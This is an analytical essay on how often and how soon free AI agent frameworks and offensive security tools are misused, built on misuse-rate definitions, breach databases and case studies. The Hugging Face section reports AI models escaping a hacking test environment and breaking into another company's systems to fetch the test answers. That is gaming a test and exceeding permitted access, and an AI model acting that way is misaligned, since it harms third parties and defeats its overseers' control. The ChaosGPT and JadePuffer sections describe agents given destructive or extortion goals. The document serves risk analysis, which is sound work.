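# How often, and how soon, free AI agent frameworks are used for deliberate harm

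## What is released, and what a misuse rate measures

An agent framework is software that connects an AI model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it carry out many steps towards a goal. Developers publish these frameworks for free on sites like GitHub, where anyone can copy, change and run them. Most are for ordinary work such as programming or office tasks. Others, known as offensive agent frameworks, look for weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Their usual stated purpose is penetration testing, in which a system's owner permits someone to attack it to find its weaknesses before a criminal does.

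Criminals can also download free AI agent frameworks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that abuse of one such framework began no later than August 2026, a month after its release. Anyone about to publish another framework would want to know how soon people will misuse it, how many will do so, and how often they will try to destroy something rather than steal it. Past cases can help answer these questions if we are careful about what we count.

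### How a framework turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop around such a model, with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings. Raschka calls the software that manages the loop a "harness", and "scaffold" is another common name for it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a harmless task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. Codex assembles a long prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders in which the agent may write, the rules on when to ask for permission and, at the end, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a request to run a command that displays the README.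 Codex runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. In later rounds the model can request other files or an edit, and Codex carries out each request and sends back the result. The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message, such as confirmation that the diagram is in place, instead of another tool request. One user request can take hundreds of rounds. When the prompt nears the limit of what the model can process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

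This loop can be used for more than diagrams. An offensive agent framework runs the same loop, but its list of tools includes security-testing tools, and it works on a computer network.

### Publishing a framework is not publishing a model

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives away the model's abilities. An agent framework usually doesn't include a model. Codex sends its requests to an address that the user can change, and most offensive frameworks also depend on a separately supplied model. The model's supplier therefore keeps some control over misuse, because it can refuse a request or close an account. It loses that control when a user switches to an open-weight model on their own hardware.

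The framework's publisher has even less control once the code is public. In November 2026 the Chinese security company ThreatBook took the offensive framework CyberStrikeAI off GitHub because attackers were using it. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks (full copies that others can change and keep online), and some independent ones stayed up, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

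The estimate depends on how much a framework adds to the model, because an attacker who cannot get the framework can still get the model. On programming tasks, frameworks no longer seem to add much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks, each under three frameworks. The framework accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. These figures probably understate the framework's effect, since the models solved nearly everything, which left little room for differences. The weakest model, Inkling, still ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the framework. The gap was wider with older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under different frameworks, and about 73% to 78% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

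The framework matters more in security work. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested three ordinary coding agents on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Using GPT-5, Codex broke into 70 of them in each of two passes, at about $28 a pass, while the other two agents broke into between 46 and 58 with the same model. Extra security instructions did not raise Codex's score, but newer models raised it substantially. However, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) kept the model fixed at GPT-5.2 and added specialised parts to a bare agent, which raised its score on the same benchmark from 54 to 77. On a harder test, a simulated network of several machines, the specialised tools alone made no difference, but a better search method raised the number of machines captured from two to three.

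So an attacker without an offensive framework can already get through more than half of such a test with a free coding agent and a good model. Publishing an offensive framework adds the rest, along with convenience, which these benchmarks do not measure. The FBI stresses that people with very little technical skill can now run complicated operations against several targets at once. A framework's contribution also changes after release because people can run it with newer models, so an estimate that assumes today's models will go out of date even if nobody changes the code.

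### Where comparable cases come from

The record of offensive agent frameworks covers barely two years, which is too short to support an estimate alone. Forecasters in this position use the rate from a set of similar older cases, called a reference class. The choice of reference class often changes the estimate more than any later arithmetic.

Offensive security tools are the closest comparison to free AI agent frameworks. They imitate an attacker so that defenders can test their systems. Metasploit, first published in 2003, is a well-known example. The developers typically mean well and ask users to run only authorised tests, but cannot enforce this. CyberStrikeAI carried such a notice. However, the older tools needed a fairly skilled user, so their record may understate how many people will take up a tool that needs less skill.

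A source leak is the publication of a malicious program's code, whether by accident, theft or choice. For example, the hacker who wrote Mirai, malware that took over routers and cameras, posted its code on a forum in 2016. Leaks show how quickly attackers adopt and modify code that is freely available and can't be withdrawn. They are a poor guide to the proportion of honest users, because few people other than researchers have a legitimate use for malware.

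Criminal services sell an attack, or part of one, to customers who don't need to know how it works. Agent frameworks also lower the skill needed to attack, so sales of these services give some idea of how many people will attack once skill is no longer a barrier. But unlike a free framework, a service has a price that puts some customers off and a seller whom the police can arrest.

### Five quantities behind one phrase

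People speak of a tool's "misuse rate" and may mean any of five things.

- The chance that anyone ever misuses a release: among comparable releases, the fraction with at least one malicious use. It needs a time limit, since the fraction can only grow as the years pass.
- The time to first known misuse: the interval from public release to the earliest documented malicious use.
- The share of users who misuse it: malicious users divided by all users.
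- The share of all attacks that use it: attacks made with the tool divided by all attacks of the relevant type, whatever the attackers used.
- The added harm per year: the damage in a year that would not have happened had the tool stayed unpublished.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures differ. Ten comparable frameworks are released, and investigators document malicious use of four of them within a year of release. One of the four has 40,000 users in its first year, and 60 of them use it to attack somebody. The first attack happens 50 days after release. The 60 attackers carry out 300 successful attacks that year, out of 100,000 successful attacks of all kinds. Each of the 300 costs the victim $50,000. In 240 of them, the attackers would have done the same damage with other tools.

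| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any misuse within a year | 4 of 10 releases | 40% |
| Time to first known misuse | release to first documented attack | 50 days |
| Share of users who misuse it | 60 of 40,000 users | 0.15% |
| Share of all attacks that use it | 300 of 100,000 attacks | 0.3% |
| Added harm per year | (300 − 240) × $50,000 | $3 million |

An opponent of the release can truthfully quote 40% and a supporter 0.15%. A journalist who adds up all the damage done with the tool gets $15 million, five times the added harm.

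The 50-day figure comes from a framework that attackers did use. Averaging the wait over misused releases alone makes misuse look faster and more certain than it was. Six of the ten releases had no known misuse after a year, so the median wait across all ten is longer than a year, however quickly the other four were misused.

The share of users who are malicious depends on the total number of users, which hardly anyone knows. CyberStrikeAI had 7,400 stars on GitHub, but a star is a bookmark, and people who star a program may never run it. If the 40,000 "users" in the example were downloads, and only 4,000 people started the software, the share of malicious users would rise from 0.15% to 1.5% with no additional attacks. The share of all attacks that use the tool also depends on how many attacks are made without it. If attacks with the tool rise by half while attacks overall double, the share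 falls from 0.3% to 0.225%, even though the tool is used in more attacks than before.

The numerator of a misuse rate, the number of cases, is also uncertain. Known cases are a minimum, because many victims never learn what was used against them or never report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are is limited. There is no reason to expect better data on agent frameworks, which are newer.

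Added harm is the hardest to estimate because it compares the world with one that nobody can observe. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) express the risk from a type of attack as expected damage per year. They calculate it from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They estimate all four for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers who have it, and take the difference. In their models, AI raised the total in seven of nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. A tool can also make an attack that would have happened anyway more likely to succeed or more damaging. Added harm includes that extra damage, which the invented example left out by assuming that the 240 attacks would have gone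 just as well without the tool.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The nine security experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. For a framework release, the study's baseline should also change to attackers who already have current models and a free coding agent. The estimated added harm is smaller against that baseline than against one with no AI.

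### Deliberate use, and the Hugging Face breach

A case counts as deliberate misuse when a person uses a tool knowing that it will harm someone who has not consented, regardless of how much the agent then does on its own. The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows why deliberate misuse needs to be distinguished carefully from other cases.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool, that performed many thousands of actions, collected credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. The company did not know which model the framework used, and it informed law enforcement. Four days later, the incident database of the OECD,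 an intergovernmental economic organisation, had an entry for the case. The entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), attributes the harm to an autonomous agent and names no operator.

OpenAI came forward as the operator on 21 July. According to OpenAI (2026), its models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, were taking an internal hacking test with their usual refusals reduced and no direct internet access. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers, and broke in to fetch them. The two companies' accounts of the break-in do not quite match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face traced the entry to a malicious dataset, whereas OpenAI described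 stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw. The companies agree on intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

People at OpenAI used a test that prompts models to attack test targets, but nobody asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The case therefore belongs under malfunctions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats separately from deliberate misuse.

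California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Even if California wins on every point, it will have shown that a developer was reckless. Such recklessness may do as much damage as crime, but its frequency depends on how laboratories run their tests, so it doesn't indicate how many outsiders will use a published tool to hurt someone.

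By contrast, an operation that Google described in November 2026 counts as deliberate misuse. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that found and exploited weaknesses with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. But people had built it for that purpose and used it against other people's websites.

Some cases fall between these two. If a tester has permission to attack one network and the agent strays into a neighbouring one, the intrusion is an accident. It becomes deliberate if the tester notices and lets it continue.

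For five days, the Hugging Face breach looked exactly like a criminal's use of an offensive agent framework, and a careful analyst could have counted it as one. Then OpenAI identified itself as the agent's operator. A smaller firm whose agent had escaped might have kept quiet, and its accident would still be counted as an attack. A victim's records show what an agent did but seldom what its operator wanted, so cases without a known operator belong under "intent unknown". The analyst can then report the misuse rate with and without them.

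### What the person deciding needs

Deciding whether to release a framework means comparing publishing it, publishing it in a restricted form, and not publishing it. The central figure is therefore the added harm under each option, given as a range. The estimate should state its time limit and the alternative tools assumed to be available, so that others can dispute them. Defensive benefits should be estimated separately, because subtracting them from the harm first would hide how uncertain both estimates are.

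Time to first misuse matters if somebody can use the interval, for example to fix known weaknesses or train detection software to recognize the tool. If nobody will, a longer interval only delays the harm. Destructive use should be reported separately because an average loss hides it. Sixty thefts of $50,000 and one attack that shuts down a hospital could cause the same financial loss, but few publishers would regard them as the same risk. The chance of any misuse is the least useful figure, though people ask for it first, because it doesn't distinguish a release that leads to one clumsy break-in from one that leads to thousands.

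## How much misuse aims at destruction

Most people who break into computer systems want money or information, and only a few want to destroy something. Thieves copy data to sell, while spies copy it quietly and try to stay in the system. Neither gains from damaging it. Extortionists cause damage, usually by encrypting the victim's files, but they offer to undo it for a payment, so they have to keep the key, which someone who wants to destroy the files doesn't need.

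Extortion is hard to classify because encrypted files look the same to the victim whether or not the key still exists. For each case, an analyst needs to record both what the attacker wanted and whether the victim could recover the data or systems. The big public datasets record only part of this information, so the share of attacks counted as "destructive" depends heavily on which column the analyst uses.

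### What the databases count

The largest regular count of motives is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces, supplied cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Of 22,624 breaches, 18,175 had a known motive. Money was a motive in 88% of those and espionage in 13%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company. The figures total more than 100% because one breach can have several motives. Espionage's share was higher, at 17%, in the previous edition, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

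Verizon's analysts pick motives from a fixed list. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014), which documents an earlier version of that list, includes financial gain, espionage, ideology, grudge, fun, fear and convenience, but not destruction. An employee who wipes a server in revenge goes under "grudge" and a protester who does so under "ideology", but an army that wipes a power company's computers has no obvious category.

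The motives closest to destruction are rare wherever Verizon reports them separately. Ideology accounts for 3% of simple attacks on web applications, 2% of breaches in public administration and 1% in transport. Among insiders who misused their access, 4% had a grudge and 2% did it for fun. Even these figures include people who leaked data but destroyed nothing.

Verizon's motive figures leave out some purely destructive attacks. They cover only breaches, which Verizon defines as confirmed disclosures of data to someone unauthorised. If an attacker wipes a company's servers without reading anything, Verizon classes the case as an "incident" and leaves it out of the motive count. The same applies to almost all denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Of the 5,514 that Verizon recorded, only three were breaches.

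Counting incidents by effect instead of motive gives a very different figure, with 53% of 31,850 incidents involving some loss of availability. That category includes deleted data, but also ransomware and traffic floods, after which victims can often restore everything.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a public database run by researchers, covers state and political attacks. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Coders assign each incident one or more types, such as data theft or disruption. An incident counts as disruption if the attackers aimed to put a computer service out of action. The researchers exclude much ordinary crime, such as ransomware attacks on commercial targets, but since February 2023 they have included all incidents against critical infrastructure.

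*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reviews the operations added to this database in 2025, 179 against targets in the European Union and 480 elsewhere. Among operations attributed to actors of Russian origin, more than 69% had disruptive elements, up from 55%. "Disruptive" is a broad category, however. In December, a traffic flood made the French postal service's websites intermittently unreachable, with no loss of data. In April, hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours, though nobody was hurt. Only 11 of the 179 operations against EU targets, about 6%, reached the highest intensity levels, and the intensity score also reflects how sensitive any stolen data was.

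| Source | Cases | What analysts code | Nearest figure to a destructive share | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, motives | 18,175 breaches | why the attacker acted | a few percent (ideology, grudge, fun) | omits attacks that disclosed no data |
| Verizon, effects | 31,850 incidents | what happened to the system | 53% | includes ransomware and traffic floods |
| EuRepoC, actors of Russian origin | part of the 2025 operations | type of incident | over 69% | covers political attacks, mostly omits crime |

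Anyone can download a free framework, so its malicious users probably resemble the mostly criminal attackers in Verizon's data more than the political ones in EuRepoC's. It seems reasonable to start by assuming that 0.5% to 5% of malicious use aims at destruction, though this is a judgement and no dataset measures the share directly. The range should be higher if the framework is likely to spread among people on one side of a war.

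### NotPetya and the Ukrainian wipers

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers sent malware to companies in Ukraine through an update to M.E.Doc, a widely used accounting program. The malware, NotPetya, then spread from machine to machine on its own, partly using a leaked exploit, and reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It encrypted disks and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the identification code that victims were supposed to send to the attackers was random and could not be used to work out the key.

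The usual estimate of the damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *Wired* in 2018. Greenberg also listed the losses of six companies: $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at Saint-Gobain, $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $188 million at Mondelez and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser. These add up to about $2.3 billion. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, which would raise the sum to $2.8 billion. The other $7 billion or so would be the losses of all other victims, including Ukrainian businesses, and is much harder to check.

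Even at $2.8 billion, NotPetya's damage was twice the $1.4 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in all of 2017. The comparison is rough, because many victims never report their losses to the FBI and NotPetya's victims were spread around the world, but it shows how one attack can cause larger losses than a year of ordinary internet crime.

Part of the reason is that extortionists have to negotiate with their victims, collect money and, if they want future victims to pay, send working decryption keys. This work limits how many victims are worth having at once. NotPetya's operators had none of it to do and no reason to stop the malware from spreading.

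Extortion can also be very expensive. Verizon puts the cost of the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion. The attack stopped production for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations. Destruction therefore doesn't dominate the total every year. Its annual average also depends on which years are counted. NotPetya alone cost $10 billion, which adds $1.1 billion a year when averaged over the nine years since, but data that starts in 2018 excludes it.

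Smaller destructive attacks have been frequent in Russia's war against Ukraine. Many used wipers, programs that erase data or make machines unusable. WhisperGate, in January 2022, came with a fake ransom note, as NotPetya had. On the day of the full-scale invasion that February, a wiper disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks between 23 February and 8 April that permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of Ukrainian organisations. In December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service.

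Few of these attacks cost nearly as much as NotPetya. A damage estimate should include separate figures for NotPetya and for a typical wiper, because treating NotPetya as typical would overstate the damage many times over, while using only the typical wiper would leave out the most important case.

### Who destroys, and what restrains the rest

States carried out the costliest of these attacks. They can build their own tools, so a free framework adds little to what they can do, though it may make an attack harder to trace to them.

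Political groups without a state's resources have more to gain from agent frameworks. The pro-Russian collective NoName057(16) mostly floods websites with traffic, and Bendiek and colleagues note that only a few of its attacks have caused long outages. If a framework let such a group get inside its targets' networks, the group could permanently destroy data instead of taking websites offline for a few hours.

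Aggrieved insiders already have access to their employers' systems, so a published framework probably adds little to the harm they do. Davis Lu, a developer at the American manufacturer Eaton, planted code that locked thousands of colleagues out of their accounts when the company disabled Lu's own in 2019. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in 2025.

Vandals, who destroy for fun or attention, are the hardest group to estimate. Many have lacked the skill to do serious damage, so past records are weak evidence of how many would if they could.

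Profit-seeking attackers avoid destruction mainly because it doesn't pay. In a guide to attackers' motives, Intel (2015) describes criminals who generally take only what they can easily turn into cash. An extortionist who destroys the data has nothing left to sell back, and victims stop paying a gang that never restores files. Very disruptive attacks also attract the police. In May 2021, ransomware from the criminal group DarkSide led to the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The group announced that it only wanted money, and it closed down within days.

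This restraint applies much more to permanent loss than to disruption. According to Verizon, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon suggests the drop in payments helps explain why attackers now try to interrupt a victim's business as much as possible. As ransoms become harder to collect, people who want only money have more reason to cause outages.

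### ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, one of the first popular agent frameworks, on 30 March 2023. Six days later, a user posted a video of ChaosGPT, the first notorious attempt to use a free agent for destruction. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* gives the video's date as 5 April.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that ChaosGPT was a modified AutoGPT running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. Its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user switched on "continuous mode", which let the program run without asking for approval between steps. The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research. When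 Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the practical result was two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The ChaosGPT video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

ChaosGPT shows that somebody may type a destructive goal into an agent framework within a week of its release, even if only as a stunt. It would be a mistake to record the six days this took as AutoGPT's time to first known misuse. Nobody was harmed, and the user, who filmed it for an audience, probably didn't expect any harm, so the case falls short of deliberate misuse. The instruction led nowhere with GPT-3.5, but a publisher can't count on the same result with current models, or on another three years in which people give such instructions only for show.

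### JadePuffer

The second case did real damage, but its operator apparently wanted money. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The title is Sysdig's name for the unknown operator. The agent entered through an exposed server used for building AI applications, collected passwords and keys, and then attacked its intended target, another organisation's production database server. It issued more than 600 distinct commands or scripts. When a login failed, it found the cause and had a working fix in 31 seconds.

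The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items on the database server, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note with a bitcoin address and an email address. It had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the items by paying. The agent then deleted entire databases. Its code included a comment that the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of any copy.

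The extortion attempt thus became destructive, apparently by mistake, since a competent extortionist would have kept the key. The payment address may also be a mistake. It appears as an example throughout bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it. Sysdig could not tell which, because it could not see the agent's instructions.

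A lost key would also fit an attack meant to destroy data, with the ransom note as cover, as in NotPetya and WhisperGate. The agent's comments count against this, because they rank databases by return on investment, which suggests that somebody wanted money. Sysdig later reported that the operator had returned with ransomware aimed at trained AI models. These can cost more than $500,000 each to train, which makes them valuable targets for either extortion or destruction.

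The sensible coding is "extortion, probable" for the aim and "permanent loss" for the effect. Sysdig worked from the code that the agent sent, so whether the victim had backups remains unknown, and the effect should carry a note to that effect. The same two columns work for the other cases:

| Case | Likely aim | Destructive aim? | Permanent loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | destruction disguised as extortion | yes | yes, except where victims had backups |
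| ChaosGPT, 2023 | publicity, with a destructive goal typed in | no | no |
| French postal service, 2025 | political disruption | no | no |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | extortion, probable | probably not | yes, unless the victim had backups |

Human extortionists have also written ransomware that destroyed files by mistake. Agents may make this more common, because an operator who couldn't have written the attack is unlikely to notice that the decryption key is missing. Permanent data loss could then become more common even if the share of attackers who want it stays the same. A publisher who estimates only how many attackers intend destruction would miss that increase.

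### When the number of capable users grows

The share of malicious users who want to destroy something can fall while their number rises, so reporting only the share could make a worse situation look like an improvement. For example, if a framework has 1,000 malicious users and 1% of them want to destroy something, that is 10 people. If easier tools raise the number of malicious users to 20,000 and the share halves to 0.5%, there are 100.

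The share of misuse aimed at destruction could fall or rise. Because crime is profitable, most newcomers may be after money, which would lower the share. But a lack of skill has also kept out vandals and angry individuals who already have a motive, and if they gain the most from a framework, the share would rise. Verizon's figures don't show which is more likely, because they describe people who were able to attack before these frameworks were available. An estimate should cover both cases, for example by halving and doubling the starting share.

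For very severe attacks, the chance that at least one happens matters more than the average. Suppose each malicious user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a destructive attack that costs billions. The yearly chance of at least one attack is then about 1% with 100 such users and 63% with 10,000. This arithmetic underlies the concern, raised over ChaosGPT in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, that individual bad actors pose serious risks.

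The calculation probably overstates the risk, because it assumes that every newcomer is as dangerous as the people already there and that each acts independently. NotPetya required a state's hackers, a hijacked software update and malware that spread by itself, and most people with a free framework will have none of these. Attackers also compete for the same victims. JadePuffer relied on old, well-known weaknesses in neglected servers, and once an owner fixes these, 10,000 people trying them will do little more damage than 100. Damage should therefore grow more slowly than the number of users, at least while their tools find mostly old flaws.

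That last condition is already weakening as models get better at finding new flaws. A low share of destructive users would be reassuring only if the publisher could also show that the number of capable users will stay small, or that the worst any of them could do is limited. Neither is easy to show for a free framework that works with whatever model comes out next.

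## How attackers took up security-testing tools

Attackers have used many of the offensive security tools published over the past twenty years or more. The history of these tools gives a fair idea of how soon attackers adopt a new one and what kinds they prefer, but it is much less useful for estimating what share of users are malicious.

### Five tools and their first known misuse

Metasploit stores ready-made attacks on known weaknesses and launches the one the user picks. Mimikatz collects passwords from the memory of Windows computers. Cobalt Strike, Sliver and AdaptixC2 are used after a break-in. Each runs a command server, from which an attacker or tester controls the computers they have broken into. Cobalt Strike is commercial, and the other four tools are free.

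| Tool | Public release | Earliest malicious use found | Interval | Known malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | 2003 | no reliable date; 2018 at the latest | unknown | criminals and states, including the Russian group Turla |
| Mimikatz | May 2011 | by September 2011, at the Dutch company DigiNotar | about 4 months | criminals and states |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | by 2016, in thefts from banks | 4 years at most | bank thieves, ransomware gangs, states |
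| Sliver | late 2019 | by December 2020 | about a year | Russian intelligence, ransomware gangs |
| AdaptixC2 | August 2024 or later | early May 2025 | 9 months at most | ransomware gangs, unidentified intruders |

The true intervals between a tool's release and its first use by attackers may be shorter, because earlier cases may have gone unreported. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* (2019), from a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, mentions Cobalt Strike's use in a ransomware campaign in May 2019, seven years after release. But a gang that robbed banks in 2016 relied on it so heavily that investigators named the gang Cobalt, and there may well be an earlier case. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Turla was using Metasploit to break into systems from about 2018, when the tool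 was fifteen years old, so that date is almost useless for estimating when attackers first used it.

Sliver's dates are better documented. Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) puts its release in late 2019 and the first adoption by attackers that Microsoft saw in December 2020. The first case may be slightly older, because Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*, with data up to 15 November 2020, already lists Sliver among four new tools that both testers and unauthorised users had taken up. The public learned of specific cases later. In May 2021, an *Advisory* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service was using Sliver. According to Cybereason's *Sliver C2 Leveraged by Many Threat Actors*, the spies probably wanted to keep their access to networks they had already entered, and by October a criminal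 group was spreading Sliver through email attachments. Microsoft's account appeared 20 months after the first misuse it describes. A search one year after Sliver's release might have found no reports of misuse.

The first misuse of AdaptixC2 has a firmer date than its release. The Hacker News' *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks* dates an early public version to August 2024, but Cyberwarzone's *AdaptixC2 Framework* reports that the developer, who goes by RalfHacker, was only expressing interest in making such a tool that month. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found AdaptixC2 on several victims' systems in early May 2025. In one case, the intruders had posed as help-desk staff on Microsoft Teams. Attackers later deployed it alongside Fog ransomware at a financial institution in Asia.

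There is also some doubt about whether AdaptixC2 was meant for security testers. Silent Push, another security company, found that RalfHacker promotes it in Russian on the messaging service Telegram and uses the label "MalDev", short for malware developer. Silent Push said the evidence was not enough to show how far RalfHacker is involved in crime. If the developer meant to supply criminals, the nine months are a poor guide to what happens after a release in good faith.

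Four usable intervals are too few to show a trend, and the shortest is for Mimikatz, the oldest of the four tools. All four are longer than the month or so before attackers abused ARTEX, the agent framework in the FBI's report.

These five cases cannot show how likely attackers are to ever misuse a new release, because the tools are famous largely for their misuse. An estimate would also need to include released tools that attackers ignored, but few people write about those because security companies do not report a tool's absence from attacks.

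### Litvak's study of 129 open tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security start-up Intezer, came closer to solving this problem by starting from the tools instead of the attacks. *The OST map* describes how he collected leading open-source offensive tools and searched for their code in millions of malware samples. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the number of tools as 129. The Daily Swig's figures add up to 109, with 80 projects that Litvak matched by their code and 29 script-based tools that he traced through security companies' reports. Neither outlet explains the difference.

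Matching code was necessary because many published tools are libraries, code that runs only once a programmer builds it into a larger program. Litvak (2020) explains in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* that security companies rarely report libraries because they are hard to recognise inside finished malware. Readable text sometimes identifies a library. Litvak found text from one library in malware linked to five names, including the North Korean state group Lazarus and the criminal operation TrickBot. But attackers can delete such text, and some did once they noticed it.

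The machine instructions are harder to disguise, but they also vary, because a compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions) produces different output depending on its version and settings. Litvak therefore compiled each library in many configurations and searched Intezer's database for the resulting patterns. The matches revealed connections between attackers and libraries that no company had reported before.

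| Type of tool | What it automates | What Litvak found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection libraries | running code inside another program's memory | among the most adopted; ReflectiveDllInjection led, then MemoryModule |
| Remote access tools | controlling someone else's computer | among the most adopted; Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar led |
| Lateral movement tools | getting from one machine to the next | Mimikatz dominated |
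| Tools that bypass Windows' request for administrator approval | gaining fuller control of a machine | UACME dominated, but Asian groups seemed to prefer Win7Elevate |
| Credential stealers | collecting login details | unpopular |

The users ranged from petty criminals to governments. Litvak told The Daily Swig that the least skilled attackers pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. More capable criminals adapted the tools and combined them with their own. The most sophisticated use came mainly from state groups, some of which used the tools to make attacks harder to trace to them, as well as to save effort. When Turla opened an attack with Metasploit and the attack failed, the victim found only traces of a tool that anybody could have used.

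Attackers largely ignored free credential stealers. (Mimikatz also collects passwords, but Litvak classified it as a lateral movement tool.) Litvak attributes the lack of interest to criminals already being able to get better ones on underground forums. If this is right, publishing another credential stealer in 2020 would have added little harm. Estimating the harm any release would add requires looking at what criminals sell to each other as well as what is free.

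Attackers also seldom used tools that required deeper understanding, even plainly powerful ones. That obstacle matters less once an AI agent can operate such tools for them.

The study still doesn't fairly represent everything that developers publish, because Litvak chose leading projects, which attackers are more likely to have heard of than a typical release on GitHub. A misuse rate from his list would probably be too high for an obscure tool and about right for one whose author expects it to become popular. Neither ZDNet nor The Daily Swig reports how many tools he found no malicious use for, so the rate can't be calculated from their accounts.

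Litvak also went through thousands of reports published by security companies since 2015 and found that references to open offensive tools rose steadily. He takes this as a sign of growing use, and it probably is, but the count would also rise if companies published more reports or became better at recognising the tools. The share of reports that mention such a tool would be a better measure.

### What a count of command servers measures

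Another way to measure misuse is to count command servers. Recorded Future scans the internet for machines whose settings reveal what software they run. In 2020 it found more than 10,000 servers, belonging to more than 80 kinds of malware and testing tool. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that 1,441 of them ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, together making up 25% of the total.

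The two tools had 2,563 servers between them. If these were 25% of the total, the total was about 10,250. The Cyber Post (2021) gives more exact shares, 13.5% for Cobalt Strike and 10.5% for Metasploit, which add up to 24% and put the total nearer 10,700. Recorded Future's figure for Amazon fits neither total. It found 471 servers there and gives this as roughly 3.8%, which implies a total of about 12,400, perhaps because some of its counts include servers set up before 2020.

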